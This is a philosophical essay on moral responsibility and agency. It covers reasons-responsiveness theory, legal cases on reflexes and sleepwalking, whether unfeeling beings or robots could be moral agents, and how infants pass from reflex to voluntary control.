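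People come to own their mechanisms as they grow up, by "taking responsibility" for them. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, restates the three conditions for this: the person must see that her choices have effects in the world, accept that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes for some of what she does, and base this view of herself on evidence. Mele objected to the second condition with the example of Phil, who thinks hard about free will, decides that nobody is truly responsible, and goes on behaving as considerately as before. It seems odd that a philosophical opinion could exempt him from blame. Fischer and Ravizza at first held that it did, but Fischer later said he was willing to drop the condition.

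We can test the theory on a small theft. Nora, a volunteer in a charity shop, notices that the till is open, thinks about her phone bill, judges that nobody will count the money before Monday, and takes £40.

The mechanism is ordinary practical reasoning, and it is Nora's own. She has known for years that what she does affects other people and that they may fairly resent some of it. To test her receptivity, we keep her way of reasoning the same and change the circumstances. She would have seen a strong reason to leave the money alone if a colleague had been about to lose her job over missing cash, and a stronger one if the colleague had also had children to feed. This pattern is understandable, and the reasons in it are moral.

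To test Nora's reactivity, we imagine a police officer at the counter. She would have seen a sufficient reason to close the till and would have closed it for that reason. One such case is enough, so she would pass even if she always saw the moral objection to stealing and never acted on it. Fischer and Ravizza defend this by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any. Nora also knew that the money wasn't hers, which satisfies a separate condition about knowledge, so she is responsible.

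In a version of a case that Frankfurt made famous in 1969, a surgeon has secretly put a device in Nora's brain that would have made her take the money if she had shown any sign of hesitating. She doesn't hesitate, and the device does nothing. Nora could not have avoided taking the £40, but she took it just as she would have without the device, and most people still blame her. Fischer and Ravizza's theory explains why. If the device had acted, a different mechanism would have been at work, and what that mechanism would have done has no bearing on the one she used. They conclude that responsibility doesn't require the power to do otherwise, which is one reason they think people could be responsible even if determinism were true.

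Suppose next that the shop's cat steals a sandwich from the counter. It would have left the sandwich alone if someone had been watching, so it reacts to something like a reason. But it recognises no moral reasons and doesn't see itself as a fair target of resentment. If a customer's arm jerks in a seizure and sweeps some coins into her bag, the movement is even further from meeting the conditions for moral assessment. No reason, not even the presence of a police officer beside her, would have changed it. Adding more steps between the start of the seizure and the jerk of her arm wouldn't make the movement responsive to reasons.

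The theory leaves an important term, "recognise", unexplained. Todd and Tognazzini describe receptivity as the ability to recognise that certain facts count for or against doing something, which presupposes a subject capable of recognition. The enormous look-up table that Block imagined could be given replies that vary with moral considerations in a perfectly understandable pattern, but it is doubtful that the table would recognise anything. What recognition requires is also at issue when people ask whether language models respond to moral reasons.

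### A phobia, an implant and a slap

Mele's best-known objection concerns a man called Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, despite incentives from his family. He misses his daughter's wedding. But Fred is even more afraid of fire than of going outside, so if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left and gone to the wedding. Weak reactivity requires only one such possible case, so the theory implies that Fred is responsible for staying at home, even though he never chose his phobia.

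Fischer and Ravizza accepted that verdict but tried to soften it. They said that being responsible for something does not entail being blameworthy for it, since people are responsible for plenty of morally neutral acts. They would not blame Fred, but they did want to distinguish him from someone with a truly irresistible urge, who would stay inside even in a fire. The two men do differ, but it is hard to see why that difference should make one responsible and the other not, given that neither could realistically have gone to the wedding.

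By 2006 Fischer was ready to strengthen the reactivity condition. Reactions could fall into "spheres of responsiveness", with the outer ones, such as leaving only because of a fire, too remote to count. He did not say where the borders between spheres would lie. The proposal seems better than the earlier answer, but it means that whether someone is responsible at all depends partly on a matter of degree.

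Alternatively, a defender could say that flight from a fire is a different mechanism from the anxious deliberation that keeps Fred indoors on a normal day. Fleeing the fire would then be no evidence about that deliberation, and the theory would give the verdict Mele wanted. But a defender could make the same move in too many cases. If we describe Nora's mechanism as "reasoning with nobody watching", adding the imaginary police officer changes the mechanism, and she may no longer count as reactive.

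Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory of how to tell one mechanism from another. They rely on what seems natural and ask readers to check that they have been consistent. In one of their cases, scientists secretly implant a strong but resistible desire for violence in Judith, who has always been peaceful, and she hits a friend when they meet for coffee. If the mechanism is her ordinary reasoning with one new desire fed into it, she took responsibility for it long ago, but if the implant is part of the mechanism, she has never taken responsibility for it. Fischer and Ravizza choose the second description and excuse her, while the philosopher Michael Bratman would blame her for giving in to an urge she could have resisted. Excusing her seems right to me only in that most people would hesitate to blame her. The theory doesn't explain that hesitation, because we have to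 decide where the mechanism ends before we can apply it.

Todd and Tognazzini attack receptivity instead. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't see that yours is. The theory seems to give the wrong result whether or not his overall pattern of recognition is understandable. If it is, the theory makes him responsible for slapping you, although he couldn't see what was wrong with it. If it isn't, the theory implies that he isn't responsible for slapping anyone, even Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason.

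Fischer and Ravizza could insist that anyone who can recognise one reason of a certain type can recognise all reasons of that type. That is plausible for promises. A friend who admits that he shouldn't have broken his promise to Jim, but says he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, is probably being obstinate. But the problem remains, because Tony could be blind to pain as a whole type of reason and receptive to all other types. Todd and Tognazzini think a sound theory must at least require that the agent could have recognised the reason that actually applied. This seems right for accountability, though it has the uncomfortable consequence of excusing a person whose indifference to others was complete enough. The distinction between attributability and accountability makes that easier to accept, because we can still think badly of him.

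### A rat that opens a door

The philosopher Mark Rowlands argued in 2012 that some animals are *moral subjects*, meaning that they act for moral reasons, such as concern for others. On his view, they need not be responsible for what they do, so praise and blame would be out of place. A creature can therefore have moral motives without being a moral agent, though people who deny that animals are moral agents sometimes assume that animals never act for moral reasons.

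Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Kant, thinks moral agency also requires the capacity to govern oneself. Animals pursue purposes, often intelligently, but their instincts, desires and emotions determine those purposes. Human beings are aware of the grounds on which they are about to act, and can ask whether those grounds are good enough. A man who notices that he is about to lie out of fear can decide that fear is no reason to lie. Korsgaard thinks morality begins with this capacity, but she doesn't think having it entitles us to mistreat animals, which are moral patients on her view too.

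In an experiment published in 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put one rat in an arena with a cagemate shut inside a narrow tube, whose door could be opened only from outside. Most of the free rats learned to open the door, but they didn't learn to open it when the tube was empty or held a toy rat. They kept opening it for a trapped cagemate even when it led to a separate compartment, where the two rats could not meet.

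What this shows depends on why the free rat opened the door. It may have found its companion's distress unpleasant and wanted to make it stop, as people turn off a car alarm. It may have wanted company, as Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014. Or it may have wanted its companion to be free of distress. An experimenter could distinguish the first motive from the third by giving the rat an easy way to move out of earshot. A rat that wanted quiet should leave, while a rat that wanted to relieve its companion's distress should still open the door.

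If the rat stays and opens the door, Rowlands could say that it acted for a moral reason, though it earned no credit. Korsgaard could accept every fact about the rat's motive and still deny that it is a moral agent, because it cannot ask whether a companion's distress is a good reason to act. They agree that the rat is not responsible but disagree about how much of morality it shares. If the rat turned out to want only quiet, Rowlands would have to give up this example, but Korsgaard's view would be unaffected.

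Nailer's account would let some animals into the moral community. "Basic" moral agency requires only the ability to have desires about others' mental states. He thinks any desire about another's welfare, autonomy or fair treatment involves this ability. A basic moral agent can deserve the mildest form of praise or blame, which is someone's good or bad opinion. "Flexible" moral agency requires the ability to represent moral reasons and guide one's behaviour by them, which makes it possible to justify oneself and to improve. Nailer tentatively finds basic moral agency in a few nonhuman species and flexible moral agency only in human beings. Even if the rat wants its companion's distress to end, he would probably want more evidence before calling it a basic moral agent, since he looks for abilities such as pretend play and recognising oneself in a mirror.

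Rowlands has a strong objection to giving reflection so much importance. Korsgaard's supporters often say that a person, unlike an animal, can step back from her motives and so isn't at their mercy. But stepping back produces another thought or motive, and it isn't clear why she would control that one if she didn't control the first. If reflection is only more of the same machinery, adding it doesn't make a creature self-governing. Korsgaard's best answer is probably that reflection matters instead because it lets a creature consider objections, which gives other people something to address. That supports treating reflection as a condition of accountability, but it doesn't show that a creature without reflection can't have moral motives, and on that point Rowlands seems to be right.

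### Drawing a line on a slope

Recognising reasons, reacting to them and reflecting on them all come in degrees, but people treat responsibility as something a person either has or lacks. John Rawls faced a similar problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought people are entitled to equal justice because they can form a conception of their own good and have a sense of justice, but these capacities also vary between people.

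Rawls relied on a *range property*, which everything within a certain range has equally. Being inside a circle is an example. In a circle of radius 1, a point 0.2 from the centre and a point 0.9 from it are equally inside. In the same way, everyone whose capacities reach a minimum could have the same moral standing, however far above it they are. Rawls was explaining who is entitled to justice, not who is open to blame, but by the same reasoning, a capacity that comes in degrees could support a yes-or-no answer about moral agency.

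The usual objection is that the minimum is arbitrary. In a circle of radius 1, a point 0.99 from the center is inside and a point at 1.01 is outside, though they are only 0.02 apart, while points at 0.2 and 0.99 count as equals despite a gap of 0.79. This doesn't matter for a circle, because the radius defines the edge, but for a human capacity someone has to explain why the edge falls where it does and why differences inside it shouldn't matter.

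A minimum isn't arbitrary if something new becomes possible there. People can't cross a river on a bridge that covers 99 per cent of it, and extending a bridge well past the far bank doesn't help them cross. If blame is partly a message, then the natural minimum is the capacity to understand that message and act on it. But as Tony shows, this understanding develops gradually, and earlier for some subjects than for others. Some cases around the minimum will therefore be unclear, and institutions will sometimes have to draw a precise line among them, as legislators do when they set an age of criminal responsibility.

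Differences above the minimum can still matter. Fischer and Ravizza separate responsibility from blameworthiness. Responsibility could then be a range property, one that everyone above the minimum has equally, while the amount of blame varies with how hard it was to do the right thing.

A defender of the threshold claim can therefore answer the objection that complexity comes in degrees while moral agency does not. But a range property must be based on a capacity relevant to the status in question, and complexity in itself is not relevant to moral agency. Similarly, points in a circle can vary in brightness, but we couldn't use a minimum brightness to identify which points are inside it.

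### When a reflex doesn't excuse

Criminal courts start from a view of harmful reflexes that is close to common sense. In *Bratty v Attorney General of Northern Ireland*, a 1961 House of Lords case, Lord Denning described an involuntary act as one in which the muscles move without any control by the mind, such as a spasm, reflex or convulsion, and held that no such act is punishable. A Queensland Courts guide for judges lists a willed act or omission as an element of every offence. It also quotes a rule that motive is generally immaterial to criminal responsibility. Moral assessment is broader, because the boy's motive for winking is most of what makes the wink unkind.

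Section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, lists movements that are not voluntary acts. These include reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, and any other movement that is not a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". Habits therefore count as voluntary, even when the person no longer wants the outcome. The section also requires only that the conduct on which guilt rests include a voluntary act, and it does not specify that this act must come last.

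*People v. Newton* (1970), a California Court of Appeal case, arose from a struggle in Oakland in October 1967. The police officer John Frey died of gunshot wounds, and Huey Newton, a leader of the Black Panther Party, was shot in the abdomen. A bus driver testified that he saw Newton pull a gun and shoot Frey. Newton denied shooting anyone. He said that Frey had struck him and drawn a revolver, that he had then felt as if someone had spilled boiling soup on his stomach, and that he remembered almost nothing more until he reached a hospital. A doctor testified that such a wound is very likely to cause a "reflex shock" reaction, in which people can lose consciousness for up to half an hour or so.

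The jury convicted Newton of voluntary manslaughter, but the appeal court reversed the conviction because the trial judge had not told the jury that unconsciousness could be a complete defence. The court explained that a person can be legally unconscious while physically acting, if he is not conscious of acting. It cited several cases in which defendants may have been in that state when they fired more than one shot. It did not find that Newton had been unconscious, or that he had fired. Two retrials ended without a verdict, and the prosecution then dropped the case.

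The judges also remarked that diminished capacity, which was only a partial defence, differs from unconsciousness in "degree only". A difference of degree could thus separate a lesser conviction from an acquittal, so the legal distinction had the structure of a range property.

In *Ryan v The Queen* (1967), the High Court of Australia reached the opposite result. In 1965 Robert Ryan held up a service station in New South Wales with a sawn-off rifle, following a plan he had found in a book. The rifle went off and killed the attendant, Noel Taylor, while Ryan was trying to tie him up. Ryan said Taylor had moved suddenly and startled him into pressing the trigger. He offered to plead guilty to manslaughter, but the prosecution refused, and the jury convicted him of murder. The High Court unanimously upheld the conviction.

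One of the judges, Sir Victor Windeyer, doubted that the shot was involuntary. A startled man who knows he is holding a gun on someone may react too quickly to think, but speed alone doesn't make a movement a reflex. Even if it was a reflex, Ryan had chosen to load the rifle, cock it and point it at Taylor with his finger near the trigger. In a later shooting case, Justice Gaudron of the High Court of Australia used *Ryan* to illustrate how hard it can be to identify the act that causes a death. Ryan may have an excuse if that act is only the final pressure on the trigger, but not if it includes pointing the rifle.

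The murder conviction is a poor guide to how much blame Ryan deserved. New South Wales law treated a killing during a serious enough crime as murder, without requiring proof that the killer meant any harm. But even Ryan's lawyers accepted that he was guilty of manslaughter, so nobody was arguing that a reflex should free him from all responsibility.

Fischer and Ravizza call this kind of reasoning *tracing*. In their examples, people have drunk too much to control themselves. Two of them may be equally unresponsive to reasons when they cause harm, but if one chose to get drunk and somebody spiked the other's drink, only the first is responsible. The court in *Newton* made the same exception when it said that unconsciousness is no defence if the defendant brought it on himself, for example by voluntary drinking. On Newton's account, he was unconscious because he had been shot, so the exception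 would not apply to him.

These two cases count against the view that the complexity of the mechanism settles the matter. If Newton did fire while unconscious, his behaviour was still complicated: he handled a gun and shot a man several times during a struggle. Ryan's finger may have moved only once, in a startle response of the simplest kind. Yet Newton would have had a complete defence and Ryan did not, because of what each had chosen to do earlier.

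Tracing blame back to an earlier choice needs limits, because almost any accident follows from one. One limit is foresight. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a man whose car killed four children when he had a seizure at the wheel, because he knew he was liable to seizures and had chosen to drive alone. If the seizure had been the first of his life, his movements and their result would have been the same, but there would have been no earlier choice to blame him for.

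## Whether consciousness is also needed

Newton's defence was that he might have been unconscious during the shooting. Being unconscious can mean feeling nothing or not knowing what one is doing. The two usually go together, so the law rarely needs to separate them, but they support different theories of moral agency.

The more ambitious theory is that a system's behaviour is open to moral assessment only if the system has phenomenal consciousness, however well organised its mechanism is. Many people would probably find this plausible. *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* reports studies in which most non-philosophers treated consciousness as important for moral responsibility, but notes that the results do not show why.

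### A person who feels nothing

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. If it touches a hot stove, it screams and pulls its hand away but feels no pain. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could do good by giving to charity and harm by insulting its friends, but doing harm isn't enough to make something a moral agent, since a hurricane can do harm too. Her argument that the zombie is not a moral agent goes roughly as follows.

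1. Moral agents are morally responsible for what they do, which requires being able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for a moral reason requires understanding why it matters and caring about it.
3. Only a being that has felt pleasure and pain can understand why hurting someone matters, and only a being with feelings can care about anything.
4. A zombie has never felt anything.
5. Therefore, a zombie is not a moral agent.

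Not everyone accepts premise 1. Semler, for example, has a category of deontic moral agents, which could act wrongly without being responsible for it. Véliz, by contrast, thinks it makes no sense to call something a moral agent if we can't also evaluate it as a responsible one.

To support premise 2, Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry people's heavy shopping. The shopper's aching arms are a reason for a kind neighbour to help, but they only trigger an instruction in the robot.

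Premise 3 is the most important. If a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move. But if it has no idea what pain is, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave. Véliz requires only that people have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. They needn't have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. This requirement is stronger than phenomenal consciousness, because a creature that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but wouldn't meet it.

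Véliz considers the objection that behaving like a moral agent is all there is to being one. She replies that a machine would probably have to follow crude substitutes for moral reasons. A robot with the rule "don't make people cry" would refuse to vaccinate children, and programmers could never add enough exceptions. She also worries that blaming machines would let their designers escape blame. Neither reply does much to show that the zombie isn't a moral agent. By definition, it would handle vaccinations as sensibly as a nurse, and the worry about designers is a good reason not to *call* machines moral agents but isn't evidence that they aren't.

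Véliz argues that psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but are not full moral agents because they lack remorse and sympathy. Since psychopaths feel pain, sentience can't be sufficient for moral agency. Véliz accepts this and claims only that sentience is necessary, because guilt and compassion depend on it. She also cites evidence that the psychopaths who tolerate pain best tend to be the most callous. But this evidence comes from people who all feel something, so it can't show what a being without any feelings would fail to understand.

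### Four capacities without feeling

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. The team can give the robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that it could have four capacities that moral agency requires: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. She asks whether a being that never has experiences could be a moral agent, not whether people need a particular experience each time they act.

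Semler argues that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind an intentional action need not be felt. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it is like to believe this. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel like anything either. A defender of the consciousness requirement could reply that people want markers as a means to something else, and that there must ultimately be something they would be glad to have or sorry to lose. Semler traces the desire for a marker back to a desire to share one's knowledge, and doubts that this desire has to be felt. But the person in this example has feelings, so the example leaves open whether a being without feelings could want anything.

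Semler's second capacity is having moral concepts, which toddlers lack even though they can act. For her, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. Even with pain, the obvious difficulty, a being that had never felt it could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that using "morally wrong" correctly requires experience of moral emotions. He compares a being without them to a blind woman with a device that detects the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could make most of the inferences that sighted people make about red, but not those that depend on how red looks. Semler thinks it too strict to say that she lacks the concept of red, since she could learn how colours affect people, and even why. Even if she has borrowed the concept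 from people who can see, as a zombie would have to borrow "pain" from people who feel it, this would show only that somebody must have the experience for others to use the concept.

Being responsive to moral reasons means noticing what is morally relevant, counting it as a reason, and changing one's decision when the reasons change. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the danger to the bystander and count it against the short route. Semler argues that he could do both without feeling anything, since people often learn about injuries from descriptions and weigh reasons coolly.

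Véliz thinks an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it feels moved by them. Semler replies that this feeling is common in human beings but not essential, and that it sometimes misleads them. If we learned that no feelings had influenced someone's long series of sensible moral decisions, we would not conclude that the person was unresponsive to reasons. Similarly, Semler says, a robot that believes helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps has acted for a moral reason. A defender of Véliz's view should object to the word "wants", because whether an unfeeling robot can want anything is the point in dispute.

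Véliz calls her view Humean because David Hume held that beliefs alone never move people to act morally, and that they need passions as well. But Semler points out that the popular modern version of Hume's theory defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action, not by how it feels. If that definition is right, a zombie has desires, including desires for other people's welfare, and the part of premise 3 about caring looks much weaker.

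The fourth capacity, moral understanding, requires more than picking the right act, which someone might do by following a rule book. Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of what people can do when they understand why an act is wrong: follow an explanation, give one in their own words, infer the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do the same in similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

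The defender will say that a small core of experience is needed to make sense of the rest. Semler answers that having been sad doesn't enable people to understand depression, and that we can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine what its suffering is like. These examples show that experience of the particular kind isn't necessary, but not that someone could do without experience altogether. We can give a person who has never eaten a mango some idea of the taste by comparing it to a peach, but the comparison won't help someone who has never tasted anything.

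Semler admits that her claim about understanding is partly speculative, because nothing we know of has moral understanding without consciousness. She concludes that her opponents must now explain what knowing how pain feels adds to knowing that it is bad. They could answer that a zombie knows pain is bad only in the way an atheist knows which foods a religion forbids. The zombie could apply the rules perfectly without seeing the point of them. This answer is reasonable but relies on an intuition that Semler does not share.

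The case for requiring experience seems stronger for some kinds of accountability than for others. A zombie that injured someone could explain why it acted wrongly and offer compensation. But Véliz argues that nobody can punish a being that feels and values nothing, because imprisonment punishes only someone who values freedom. Semler accepts that praise meant to make someone happy would also be out of place. She also accepts that her argument won't persuade people who, like Strawson, put emotions at the centre of responsibility. Perhaps an unfeeling being could owe us an explanation and compensation without deserving to suffer.

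### Knowing what one is doing

Neil Levy's book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) defends a weaker requirement, that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that make it morally good or bad. Caruso (2015) explains in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* that these are the facts as the person takes them to be. The information must be influencing what she does, and she must be able to recall it easily and use it in reasoning.

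Levy's requirement is awareness, and he says explicitly that he does not mean phenomenal consciousness. A philosophical zombie would meet it as well as a conscious person would. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) also argues that people are excused because they are unaware of the circumstances or consequences of their acts, not because they lack felt experience.

Levy bases his account on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain broadcasts conscious information to many of its systems at once. A person can then check what she is doing against her other beliefs and values. Information she is not conscious of reaches fewer systems, so she can't assess it in this way.

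Levy judges the participants in two experiments differently. In the first, people chose between a man and a woman for police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and participants tended to rate whichever quality the man had as more important. Levy thinks that participants who would have rejected this sexism if they had noticed it were not directly responsible for it. In the second, trainee ministers on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Of those in a hurry, 10 per cent stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those who were not. Levy does not excuse the trainees who walked past, because although they may not have known how much being in a hurry affected them, they apparently knew the man was in need.

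Nailer's example of a forgotten promise is awkward for this view. Someone who has forgotten a promise isn't aware that she is breaking it, so Levy's condition seems to excuse her unless we can blame her for something earlier, such as not writing the promise down. Many people would blame her anyway, for not caring enough to remember.

### Kenneth Parks

Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 km to the home of his wife's parents, who were asleep. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and said he had just killed two people. *R. v. Parks* (1992) records that he had gambling debts and had lost his job for stealing about $30,000 from his employer. But he got on very well with his parents-in-law, who had planned a supper that day to discuss his problems.

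Parks said he had been sleepwalking. Five medical experts, sceptical at first, supported him, and the prosecution called none to contradict them. The jury acquitted him of murder, the judge acquitted him of attempted murder, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal. A "disease of the mind" would have meant a verdict of insanity instead. The Supreme Court held that his sleepwalking was not one, but left open that sleepwalking might be in another case with different evidence. An English court had reached the opposite result a year earlier, after doctors described a violent sleeper's condition as pathological. Spitz and Grant (1993), in *R. v. Parks*, complain that the Canadian judgments did not satisfactorily clarify the test.

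If the experts were right, Parks's case shows again that a person can be completely excused for complicated behaviour. According to Levy, sleepwalkers follow "action scripts", well-practised chains of movements in which each step triggers the next, as when a driver changes gear. Caruso mentions another sleeper who got up, logged on and sent three emails in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks. Sleepwalkers following a script can respond to some cues, such as the layout of the streets, but Parks was not aware that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop. Levy concludes that Parks lacked the regular receptivity to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require.

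The verdict leaves open whether Parks felt anything. The experts said that a sleepwalker cannot plan, intend or appreciate what he is doing, and the law required no more than that. One of them testified that in this stage of sleep the cortex is in effect in a coma, and that deeper structures, which evolved in lower animals, control movement more or less by reflex. Anyone who thinks those animals have feelings could suppose that Parks had some too. His behaviour can't settle the question, just as the behaviour of the brainless frogs couldn't. Caruso calls his memory fragmented and *While You Were Sleepwalking* describes it as completely absent, but neither account would settle the question, because people can forget experiences.

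Suppose Parks did feel something that night, perhaps terror, but had no idea whom he was attacking. The verdict would presumably have been the same, and most people would still excuse him. This supports Levy's condition but doesn't count against Véliz. She is asking what kind of being can be a moral agent, and Parks was capable of feeling pain whether or not he felt any that night. We would need a being that was fully aware of what it was doing but had never felt anything to test her view.

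### Back to the threshold

Levy's condition fits the version of the threshold claim that is about organisation, at least if organisation is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. Parks's brain kept all its parts when he fell asleep, but on Levy's account, information in some of them stopped reaching the others.

A zombie has the same parts and organisation as the person it copies, so according to the threshold claim, if the person is a moral agent, the zombie is too. Véliz denies this. If she is right, complexity matters only insofar as it produces experience. She doubts that computing power alone will produce it, because feeling may also require a body.

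A defender of the threshold claim could reply that zombies are impossible. Physicalists, who think that everything in the universe is physical, hold that an exact physical copy of a conscious person would be conscious too. If so, the right physical organisation could be enough for moral agency even if Véliz is right, but only because experience would come with it.

If Semler is right, a system could be a moral agent whether or not it had experiences, as long as its organisation gave it her four capacities. If only beings with experiences can be wronged, her view also allows for an unfeeling robot that could wrong people although nobody could wrong it.

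## How children pass from reflex to responsibility

Other people can wrong a newborn, but he can't wrong them, which is the reverse of the unfeeling robot that Semler's view allows for. Fifteen years later, most people will hold him responsible for nearly everything he does on purpose. The boy who winked to mock his friend must have gone through this change, and following a child through it is a good way to test the threshold claim. If the amount of complexity matters, a child should become responsible as his nervous system becomes more complex. If particular forms of control matter, he should become responsible bit by bit, as he acquires them.

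### What a newborn does

If a doctor presses a finger into a newborn's palm, the baby's fingers close around it. If she then pulls gently, this stretches the tendons in the baby's fingers and he clings on. *The Grasp Reflex and Moro Reflex in Infants* (Futagi, Toribe and Suzuki, 2012) reports that ultrasound scans show fetuses gripping the umbilical cord from sixteen weeks. All healthy babies have this grasp reflex for their first three months, and it has usually gone by six months.

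Babies born without cerebral hemispheres also grasp, so the reflex does not depend on the hemispheres. In one adult whose grasp reflex returned after brain damage, the hand responded 40 milliseconds after an electric shock to the nerves at the wrist. That is about as fast as the quickest stretch reflex in the arm, and too fast for the signal to have travelled to the cortex and back.

The reflex can reappear in adults like this one. Researchers found it in 21 of 32 patients with damage to the inner side of a frontal lobe, and in 8 of 30 with damage to the outer side. Futagi and colleagues conclude that the spinal circuit survives infancy and that brain areas involved in planning movements suppress it. As those areas mature, the baby begins to grasp things voluntarily. A doctor testing an older infant may have to repeat the test several times to tell whether the grip is reflexive or voluntary.

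*Primitive reflexes as candidate quantitative readouts of hierarchical inhibitory control* gives a similar explanation for rooting, in which a baby turns towards a touch on the cheek, ready to feed. Rooting usually fades at two or three months, according to *The Key Aspects of Neonatal and Infant Neurological Examination*.

Stepping seems to follow the same pattern. A newborn held under the arms with his feet on a table will usually make alternating steps, and his legs can carry up to 40 per cent of his weight. *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* reports that this stops at one or two months, long before babies walk unsupported at 11 to 19 months. But the steps return when the baby is in water, which supports his legs, and daily practice can keep him stepping on dry land. *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* explains that babies put on fat so quickly in their first two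 months that their legs become too heavy to lift when they are upright.

The grasp reflex fades because the brain gains control over it, while stepping fades largely because the legs put on fat. The disappearance of a reflex is therefore not enough to show that a child is gaining self-control.

### A foot tied to a mobile

In the 1960s the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier was trying to study for exams while her six-week-old son cried. He liked to watch the mobile above his crib, so she tied it to his foot with a belt. He kicked more when the belt connected him to the mobile and stopped when it didn't. Sen and Gredebäck tell this story in *Making the World Behave* (2021) and describe the experiment that followed, which Rovee and Rovee published in 1969 as *Conjugate Reinforcement of Infant Exploratory Behavior*.

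The procedure that later became standard has three phases.

1. For three minutes, a ribbon connects the baby's leg to an empty stand, and the experimenter counts his kicks.
2. For nine minutes, the ribbon connects his leg to the mobile. The more he kicks, the more it moves.
3. For three minutes, the ribbon goes back to the empty stand.

In the 1969 experiment, babies of two to three months doubled or tripled their kicking within minutes of being connected. One reviewer called this something a cockroach could learn. Another didn't believe the data, because the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had said babies could not do it. Piaget had watched his two-month-old son, Laurent, wave his arms while they were attached to toys above his crib, and thought Laurent was only expressing joy.

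Rovee-Collier had a good answer to Piaget. In later experiments, the babies moved only the connected leg more, and when she moved the ribbon to the other leg, they kicked more with that one and less with the first. If they had been kicking only because they were happy, they would presumably have moved all their limbs more.

This still doesn't prove that the baby moves the mobile on purpose. If something pleasant follows a kick, he may kick more without knowing that kicking causes it, as a rat might with a lever. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* notes that an artificial agent with no model of what its actions cause can produce the same steady rise in movement. The third phase looks like better evidence of purpose, because many babies keep kicking vigorously after the ribbon comes off, as if trying to get the mobile moving again. But in an experiment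 by Watanabe and Taga, they didn't favor the leg that had worked, so they may simply have been frustrated.

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, looked more closely at how the change happens. They tracked the feet of 16 babies aged three to four months with infrared cameras, a hundred times a second. They added a phase in which the experimenter moved the mobile before connecting it to a baby's foot. During this phase, the babies' foot movement fell by 34 per cent, and some froze to watch. This suggests that a moving mobile doesn't simply excite babies, since excitement should have made them kick more.

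During this phase the babies moved the foot that would later control the mobile about 6 metres a minute. They moved it about as much in the first minute after the ribbon connected it to the mobile, but about 10 metres in their most active minute. After the ribbon came off they kept up the higher rate, though the mobile was still. They typically kicked for about three seconds, then stayed still for two. Sloan and colleagues think the pauses are informative, because a baby who never stopped kicking could not rule out that the mobile was moving by itself.

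The team tested whether babies discover their control suddenly by locating the point at which each baby's rate of movement rose most steeply. Among the babies who became active enough to count as having learned by the usual standard, the steepest rise came early for some, midway for others and late for the rest. The early group also changed most abruptly. One boy who met the standard nearly doubled his rate about 95 seconds after the ribbon went on, while a girl who also met it was still speeding up gradually after six minutes.

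If this is agency, it seems to appear suddenly in some babies and gradually in others, but the evidence is thin. Any uneven record has a steepest point, whether or not the baby discovered anything there, and dividing so few babies into three groups leaves only a handful in each. The detailed account of a sudden discovery is about one boy. Sloan and colleagues describe what emerges as "conscious agency", but they measured the movements of feet and a mobile, which don't show what the boy was conscious of. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, add that the effect seems less robust in laboratories than in babies' homes.

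A kick that a baby controls can look just like a knee jerk. Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues argue in *Infants in Control* (2025) that to tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the circumstances and see whether the baby adapts.

They tested eye movements, which babies control earlier than their limbs. The 45 babies they analysed were six to ten months old. Each saw a picture with toys or animals in two opposite corners. A plain colour then covered the picture, and a small square of the cover vanished wherever the baby looked, so the baby could uncover the picture by looking around. The objects were sometimes in one pair of corners and sometimes in the other. The babies looked more at whichever corners were hiding objects.

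A baby might look there only because he remembers seeing a toy there, without knowing that his looking uncovers it. But nothing on the screen attracts his eyes, so he is at least directing them by what he remembers. Even this basic control develops in one part of the body before another. Babies begin to move their eyes in anticipation of events at three to four months and to reach for objects at four to six months, but they don't plan their arm movements well until their second year.

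### Doing one thing to get another

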